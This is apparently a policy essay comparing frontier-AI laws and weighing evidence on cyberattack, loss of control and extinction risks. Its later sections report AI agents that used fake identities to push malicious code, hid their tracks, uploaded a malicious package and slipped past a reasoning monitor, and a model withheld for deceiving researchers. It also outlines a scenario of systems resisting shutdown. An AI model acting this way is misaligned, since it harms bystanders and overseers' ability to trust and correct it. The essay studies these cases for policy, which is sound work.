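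This definition sets a minimum severity but gives no figure for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also excludes the hospital attacks in the earlier example. Each attack cost $50 million, and the $1 billion minimum applies to a single incident, so even dozens of attacks a year would not meet it. The criminals also directed the attacks themselves, and the law counts a cyberattack only when the model acts largely on its own. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires providers to consider how their models might help human hackers.

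A developer that meets both triggers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 were stricter. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue trigger from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a state department now recommends updates, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The European Commission can change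 the EU's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, so it can probably react faster when the technology changes.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and a new office within the state's financial regulator oversees them. The RAISE Act exempts universities doing academic research, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

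Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, with the same triggers and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires an independent auditor to check each year whether the developer has followed its framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry lobbying. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028.

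The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge the product. The comparison fits, but it also points to a weakness, since an investor who dislikes a company's disclosures can sell the shares, while the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, which is a reasonable defence of these laws as a first step.

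The penalties are modest by European standards. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

### What California has learned so far

SB 53 is less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet of whether it prevents harm. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes it mainly as a way of producing evidence, which is close to Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and officials check what they disclose.

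The Carnegie report identifies several decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The level of detail matters because a vague promise is easier to keep than a specific one. The report also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state has evidently made more progress on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one who joined Anthropic and another who joined the California emergency services office, which receives the incident reports.

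White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is monitoring compliance with SB 53 and has sued OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its models during testing. Bonta cites the suit as a sign that existing laws apply to AI companies.

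### Proposals in Washington

Congress has passed no general law on the most powerful models. The proposals of 2026 differ in how far they would rely on scenarios:

- The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan House draft from June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from regulating the development of models for three years.
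- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill from September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department of AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the next day would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that fines could reach $250,000 per violation per day, which comes to about $91 million over a year.
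- The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and leading AI companies published in October, is voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path toward self-regulation.

Sanders's ban relies most heavily on a feared scenario, and officials would need a test for superintelligence to enforce it. The Great American AI Act is closest to the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks blocking state laws would make it harmful overall. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, disagrees about state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, about a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, he argues that a federal law must replace the state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The states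 have partly prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet some state duties through substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

Nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). When a new Congress begins on 3 January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

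### SB 27: a cap on research because of a scenario

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that go well beyond SB 53. Both respond to the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build ever more capable successors faster than people can check them. In November, Governor Newsom had proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

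The first bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who supports both bills, explains in *RTFB* that AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover Kestrel, and place outside evaluators inside the large developers. It would also add recursive self-improvement to the list of catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk themselves, whereas the sponsors of SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, have already judged the danger serious enough to limit a measurable quantity. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. A developer could devote only a certain percentage of its compute to research on advanced AI. It would also have to wait for a set period after finishing a model before using it in its own research, although it could sell the model to customers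 at once. The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank.

These limits apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on research and development in the past 12 months. Northmoor's research spending is $0.8 billion, so SB 27 would not cover it.

Suppose the legislature sets the cap at 40%, and a larger company uses 55 units of compute for research and 45 for everything else. It could cut its research to 40 units and move the other 15 to its customers. But it could also keep all 55 units of research and add 37.5 units of capacity for customers, because

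55 / 137.5 = 40%

A cap on the share would therefore slow research least at companies whose sales are growing fast. Companies might even buy more chips because of the cap.

The company could also reduce its reported share by choosing how to count, since Lifland and colleagues note that the bill lets each developer pick its own method. If half the chips do research at 40% of their theoretical speed and the other half serve customers at 20%, research accounts for two thirds of the operations performed but only half of the theoretical capacity. The company would therefore report the share of capacity, because it is lower.

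Lifland and colleagues are more worried about an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could avoid the waiting period by running its automated research on a smaller model, such as one distilled from a larger model. Independent checks of the monthly compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. They still support the bill and think it might, at best, slow AI development by about a year. Because they have advised one of the bill's sponsors, their criticism is more notable than their support.

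SB 27 would also let the state's emergency services office impose further limits. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Setting the later limits would therefore involve some of the weighing of costs that critics of precaution ask for. The initial cap would apply without these findings, so the legislature needs to weigh the costs itself when it fills in the bill's blanks. The legislature will start work on the bill in January, and the Great American AI Act could override parts of the bill if Congress passes the current draft.

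### China regulates the output more directly

China's rules rely less on compute. The interim measures of 2023 apply to services that offer generative AI to the public, and those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A service's use and reach therefore trigger the rules, but the duties concern properties that an inspector can count.

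A 2024 technical standard sets the sample sizes and pass rates for the assessment. A developer must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. It must then put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

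A model can sometimes meet even these thresholds by luck. If 89% of a model's answers are acceptable in the long run, the model has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions. A developer that can repeat the test with new questions will probably pass before long.

Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content, with a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The EU has similarly required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form since August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on sale.

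The Chinese rules come closest to governing measurable properties, but they also depend on a view of what is harmful. The standard's first category of unacceptable content is violations of "core socialist values". Somebody has to decide which answers violate those values before an inspector can count them. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, trace the differences between the Chinese, European and American systems to culture, politics and economics. The choice of what to count is a good example of such a difference.

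### The laws side by side

| Law | Trigger | Duty | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | A general-purpose model, in practice one above 10²³ FLOP | Document the model and summarise its training data | The documents against the files and training records |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision under Annex XIII | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The compute total, and whether the tests support the provider's conclusions |
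| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk; report incidents | Accounts, compute records, and conduct against the framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | The same, and the timing of reports |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | The same | Much the same, with a yearly independent audit | The same, with the auditor's findings |
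| California SB 27 (proposed) | More than $1 billion a year on research, and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Keep research below a set share of compute; wait before using new models for research | Records of which chips did what, and when |
| China, filing | A public service that could influence opinion | Pass tests of data and answers, then file | The samples, and the share of acceptable answers |
| China, labelling | A service that generates content | Add a visible or audible notice and hidden metadata | The content itself |

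### Does "systemic risk" mean anything?

Critics of the AI Act complain that "systemic risk" is a name for uncertainty and that companies get to decide what it covers. The definitions partly support this complaint. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affects the EU market, because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model has them once it passes the compute threshold. An official can therefore classify Kestrel as a systemic risk without identifying anything it might do or how likely that is.

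Under the distinction Fry takes from Black, this is uncertainty rather than risk. Lawmakers may still have good reasons to act under uncertainty, and the classification mainly requires the provider to investigate; it does not ban anything. Presuming that a very capable model deserves investigation takes much less evidence than presuming that it is dangerous. The name is still unfortunate because it suggests that somebody has already assessed the risk.

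The complaint about companies is more serious. Suppose Northmoor decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it makes a biological attack three times as likely to succeed, and a rival sets its limit at ten times. Both could follow the Code's steps faithfully and still reach opposite decisions about a model that makes success five times as likely. Uuk reports on an open letter in which several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check compute figures and test results itself.

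The Code limits companies' freedom, however, by naming four risks they must consider and requiring them to set their tiers in advance and justify them. The Commission can also test a model itself and order changes if it disagrees with the provider. It is doubtful that 36 people can do this for 30 companies, but that is more a staffing problem than a problem with the legal definitions.

The American laws define the harm more clearly but give companies similar discretion. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, but not how much risk of one is acceptable. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a developer follows the developer's own framework, so a company that promised very little could pass every year. Coglianese and Crum would expect some of this discretion under any law that makes companies manage their own risks, and it is defensible while regulators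 know less than the companies do.

Letting companies set their own risk tiers becomes harder to defend as the reports accumulate. After reading 30 companies' assessments of biological risk, the AI Office should be able to tell which tiers are unusually lax. It could then press for the next version of the Code to include a minimum tier, such as a limit on how much a model may increase attackers' success rate, and a standard way to measure it. The first limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies and their critics could at least argue about the same number.

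## Are the feared scenarios still speculative?

People who object to rules about AI catastrophes often call the catastrophes speculative. They may mean that nobody has observed a case, that nobody has shown how the harm would come about, or that nobody can defend a probability for it. A scenario can be speculative in one sense but not the others. Before July 1945 nobody had observed an atomic explosion, but physicists had run a chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, so they knew the basic mechanism worked. The anthrax letters of 2001 were an observed biological attack, but officials can infer little from them about how often to expect such attacks.

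One well-documented incident can answer the first complaint, and a good experiment can answer the second. The third is harder to answer because doing so takes a long record of similar cases or a reliable theory. The best-known criticism of extinction warnings focuses on this third complaint.

### Estimates of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue roughly as follows:

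1. A government that limits people's freedom must justify this to them, so it must be able to explain any probability it relies on.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways: by counting similar past events, by calculating it from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement.
3. There are no past events similar enough to extinction by AI.
4. There is no theory from which anyone could calculate the chance.
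5. Forecasters' judgements differ enormously, and no track record can show whose are right.
6. Therefore governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of these estimates.

Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable record of smaller events from which to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, and this part of the argument is hard to dispute.

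Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the spread of opinion with a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and forecasters with good records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

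The claim about track records is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, on a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. But they assume that the two forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in much the same way, and the number falls to the order of 100,000. If all those questions also concern events with a true probability below 1%, one or two thousand would be enough. An organisation could run that test given enough time, but it wouldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting coups and bank failures is also good at forecasting extinction.

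They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens can receive an infinite penalty. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and 10% sure that it is one in ten. The best report under such a rule is about 1%, far above the risk the forecaster thinks most likely. But 1% is also the weighted average of the two possibilities, so a policymaker should want that number.

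One reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no better record of past extinctions to base this on than anyone else. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That political principle is respectable, but it doesn't come from the statistics, and someone who thinks developers are endangering everybody else would put the burden on the developers.

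Another reader noted that an estimate of extinction risk already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. A legislator needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, and an estimate of 3% doesn't show that.

Whether the estimates mean anything matters more than their size. With the invented payoffs used earlier for the precautionary argument, a catastrophe a hundred times worse than the basic case justified regulation once its probability exceeded one in 9,000. Both medians in the tournament are far above that, so a legislator who trusted either group would regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake makes almost any probability decisive. Their criticism applies to Tokson's argument more than to most, because he relies on surveys of AI experts to show that the risk is more than trivial, and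 they think policymakers should ignore such surveys. It applies less to the laws in Europe and California, because none of them depends on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to use expert judgement without hiding how little evidence supports it. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you know only that between one and four of the six sides have stars, so the chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief" and the upper one "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

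An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25% could mean that the evidence is nearly complete or that there is almost none, as long as what exists weighs three to one against extinction. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This is sensible and easy to do, but legislators must still decide how to act when the evidence on both sides is weak.

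### Risk management and unknown outcomes

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) objects to risk-based regulation of generative models in general. She argues that risk management works when people know the possible outcomes and can say how likely they are. Engineers could roughly do this for older software, which they built to be precise. But they build generative models to produce endless variety, and the models interact with societies that nobody fully understands. Rules cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, so some harm is inevitable. Howell concludes that lawmakers should write rules for particular uses and concentrate on compensation and insurance.

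Her point about prevention is true of outcomes nobody has thought of. But people have thought about AI-assisted hacking in great detail, though they lack a good estimate of how often it happens. A developer can test for a foreseen danger and add safeguards against it without knowing its frequency.

Howell's remedy faces the difficulties with liability described earlier, because insurers also need probabilities and a small developer can't pay for a catastrophe. It suits harms that are limited, varied and surprising, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but offers little after an epidemic.

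### What would count as evidence

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, published a paper in *Science* on how evidence should guide AI policy. In an interview about the paper, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani points out that fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health officials may want randomised trials, while economic officials act on forecasts. Insisting on observed harm therefore means choosing one standard among several.

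Bommasani and his colleagues want evidence to be credible and actionable. A company's claim that its model passed a safety test is more credible if outsiders ran the test and disclosed who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad results. Evidence is actionable if it helps an official choose what to do. Evidence about biological attacks, for example, might show that screening orders for genetic material would stop more attackers than a filter on the model.

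They put particular weight on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines allow. In the earlier example of hospital attacks, Kestrel's marginal risk was the $100 million it added to the expected yearly loss. Measuring marginal risk avoids blaming AI for things that criminals could do anyway, but the result depends on the baseline. If a rival releases an equally capable model the next month, the rival model's marginal risk is zero if the baseline includes Kestrel and $100 million if it doesn't. A series of developers could each release a model slightly riskier than the last and truthfully report a small marginal risk every time. A law that uses marginal risk should fix the date of the baseline.

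The *Science* paper, following an international scientific report, placed scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and breaches of privacy among the harms that AI already causes. It placed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those with only partial evidence. By December 2026 the evidence on two of these had grown a great deal:

| Scenario | Observed case? | Demonstrated mechanism? | Defensible probability? |
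|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes, but no catastrophe | Yes | Roughly, for common attacks; not for a catastrophe |
| Loss of control | Yes, for agents that exceed their limits; no, for agents that nobody can shut down | In part | No |
| Extinction | No | Only for the early steps | No |

### Cyberattack

The 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking mostly as a hypothetical. According to the blogger foxphilip in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 edition describes real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

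On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software, and did not release it to the public.

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who had called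 the two models equally good were relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If these organisations spent five times as much on searching in May and found 3.6 times as many flaws, each dollar would have found fewer flaws than before. Nobody has published the figures needed to separate the effect of more searching from the effect of a more capable model.

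Curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, provides a partial check because its maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvement was probably in raising fewer false alarms and identifying which flaws matter. These improvements can still save a security team a lot of work.

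Some security professionals thought governments had overreacted to Anthropic's Mythos model. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but said the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effect in the field. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the clearest improvement in attacks with many steps, but the journalist Quinn reported that the institute's tests could not show whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

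These doubts are about the size of the effect in practice. Counts of reported flaws can't settle them, because harm to the public depends on how many flaws attackers exploit. Suppose companies report 1,000 serious flaws a month and attackers exploit 20 of them, or 2%. If reports rise to 3,620 because defenders are searching harder and fixing what they find, attackers may still exploit only 20, or about 0.6%. If the share stays at 2%, they exploit 72, more than three times as many.

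Lohn notes that hacking intrusions are common enough for statistics, which makes them the closest equivalent in this debate to small asteroid impacts. Extrapolating from small attacks to larger ones is less reliable than it is for asteroids, because attackers change their methods when defences improve. It is weaker still for attacks far larger than any so far, such as one that causes a long failure of a national power grid.

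### Loss of control

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

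In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

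AISI had made these attacks easier than they should have been. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as was then normal in its cyber tests, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed.

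Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and some agents built on what earlier ones had left, so the runs weren't independent.

The incident was one of several. AISI compared it with one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July and three that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own and published an assessment of all four. In the worst, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's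 database.

#### Did the model think it was real?

An agent that attacks people because it thinks they are characters in an exercise is less alarming than one that knows they are real. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. In Anthropic's own incidents, this was partly excusable because the instructions said the model had no internet access.

AISI and Anthropic both reran the situations to see how far the model's apparent belief that its targets were simulated explained its attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation. They found that the model's reasons for thinking the targets weren't real were often invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar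 results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

Anthropic edited the record of the PyPI incident to make the real internet easier to recognise, then had Mythos 5 continue from there. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that pursuing the task had biased the model's reading of the evidence.

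These experiments make it hard to dismiss the attacks as an honest mistake. But the experiments and the incident records fit a reckless pursuit of a task better than the plan to escape human control that some people fear. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. The agent in AISI's incident did cover its tracks, but apparently to get its code approved and finish the exercise.

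No agent prevented people from stopping it, either. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the activity had by then gone on for up to three days. A general security system raised the alarm when it detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic's results on detection are less reassuring. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

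In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains such improvements.

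#### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

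OpenAI's test results are weaker evidence of danger than AISI's incident, because OpenAI designed and ran the tests and set the standard that the model failed. They are better evidence about regulation, because a company turned a scenario, an agent that deceives its operators, into two measurable properties and gave up a product launch over the results. AISI's report on its incident had made the same properties a public concern about eight weeks earlier, but no law required OpenAI to choose that standard or to stop when the model failed it.

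### Extinction

Warnings of extinction usually involve a longer chain of events. A typical version about loss of control has six steps:

1. AI agents use means that their operators haven't authorised.
2. They deceive people in the process.
3. Developers fail to detect or remove these tendencies in time.
4. Some system acquires aims that outlast its task and acts to stop people from shutting it down.
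5. That system becomes able to defeat organised human resistance.
6. The outcome is the death of everyone, and not a lesser disaster.

The July incidents are direct evidence for the first two steps, but the evidence on the third is mixed. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect behaviour this severe from Mythos 5, whereas OpenAI's checks did catch GPT-6.1 Astra.

The last three steps rest on argument. People who find the fourth step plausible argue that a system with almost any long-term aim would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the aim afterwards. Nobody has shown that training produces such aims, and Anthropic looked for goals beyond the task and found none. On the fifth, a single maintainer was enough to defeat the attack in July, but AI is improving so quickly that this is weak evidence about future systems. The blogger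 titotal argues similarly in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the systems people are worried about.

Modest disagreements over these steps can produce very different totals. Suppose two people both take the first three steps for granted. One gives each of the last three a 10% chance, given the steps before it, and gets

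0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

The other gives each a 63% chance and gets

0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 25%

These totals match the figures Lohn cites for a group of sceptics and a group of worried experts, which differ by a factor of 250. The groups didn't necessarily reason this way, but the example shows why more evidence about the first three steps wouldn't narrow the gap between their estimates. Narrowing it would take evidence about the later steps.

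### What each side can claim, and what should change its mind

Ferrari and others who would regulate measurable properties can fairly argue that nobody should write an estimate of extinction risk into law, and that nearly everything known about these dangers came from running models and inspecting records. But they can no longer group hacking or deceptive agents with extinction as speculative risks. AISI notes that deception as a by-product of pursuing a task was largely theoretical until recently. A critic could reasonably have called it speculative in 2023, but that description would have been wrong within three years.

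They should take extinction more seriously if a model continued an attack after unambiguous evidence that its targets were real and off limits, or worked to prevent its own shutdown when no task it had been given required this. Either would be evidence for the fourth step, which has almost none now.

Supporters of precaution can say that they described the mechanism before anyone observed it, and that a government that waited for an incident would have started work only in the summer of 2026. But the incidents don't confirm the rest of the chain. Supporters should worry less about loss of control if the rate of such attacks falls to near zero over several generations of models, in tests that the models can't tell from real work.

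A test of the fears about hacking is already under way. Epoch predicted that attacks would succeed much more often if models like Mythos became widely available, unless companies fixed flaws much faster. Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. If losses from hacking stay flat through 2027 without a big improvement in defences, people who called the alarm over Mythos overblown will have been largely right, but if losses triple, they will have been wrong. A rise of 10% would prove little, since losses vary that much anyway.

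Supporters of regulating uses can point out that ordinary caution stopped the worst attack. A maintainer read the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it on an isolated system. Yet no customer was using the model, so a rule for hospitals or banks would not have applied. A rule for large AI companies might not have applied either, because the test took place at a government institute. The case for regulating only uses will become hard to maintain if more of the serious incidents happen during testing and research, but much stronger if most of the losses turn out to involve a few kinds of customer.

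Bommasani and his colleagues suggest that people with such different expectations could agree on a law that settles in advance what will happen if particular evidence appears. For example, a law could require live monitoring of any agent with internet access if independent testers found that the model attacked outsiders in more than 5% of runs. Someone who thinks this will never happen gives up little by agreeing. A developer would need 59 independent runs without an attack to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate under those test conditions was below 5%. A model that attacked in 5% of runs would have less than a 5% chance of completing that many without an attack.

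## Do measured properties predict harm?

A rule that requires monitoring once a model attacks outsiders in more than 5% of test runs is useful only if those runs resemble the model's later work. Other property-based rules depend on longer chains of inference. A compute threshold assumes that more computation makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. A limit on a test score avoids the first assumption, but the score must still reflect something people could do with the model. Researchers have plenty of evidence about how compute relates to capability, but very little about how capability relates to harm.

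### Compute as a proxy for capability

The case for compute starts with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A program gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the fourth. It does this for every word and averages the results. A probability of 50% for "chocolate" gives a loss of 0.69 on that word, and 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss is better.

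In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute cut the loss by about 11%, over a wide range of model sizes. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has since gone along with better reasoning, mathematics and hacking. If one model was trained with 1,000 times as much compute as another from the same year, a regulator can be fairly sure without testing them that it is more capable.

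Comparing models by training compute is much less reliable when the models come from different years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, and the compute needed for a given ability halved roughly every 13 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today, the EU's threshold, would take 2.3 × 10²³ in six years. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, a millionth of the threshold, so large models may follow a different trend.

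One company's result suggests the gains can be at least as big at larger scale. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic puts its total at around half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

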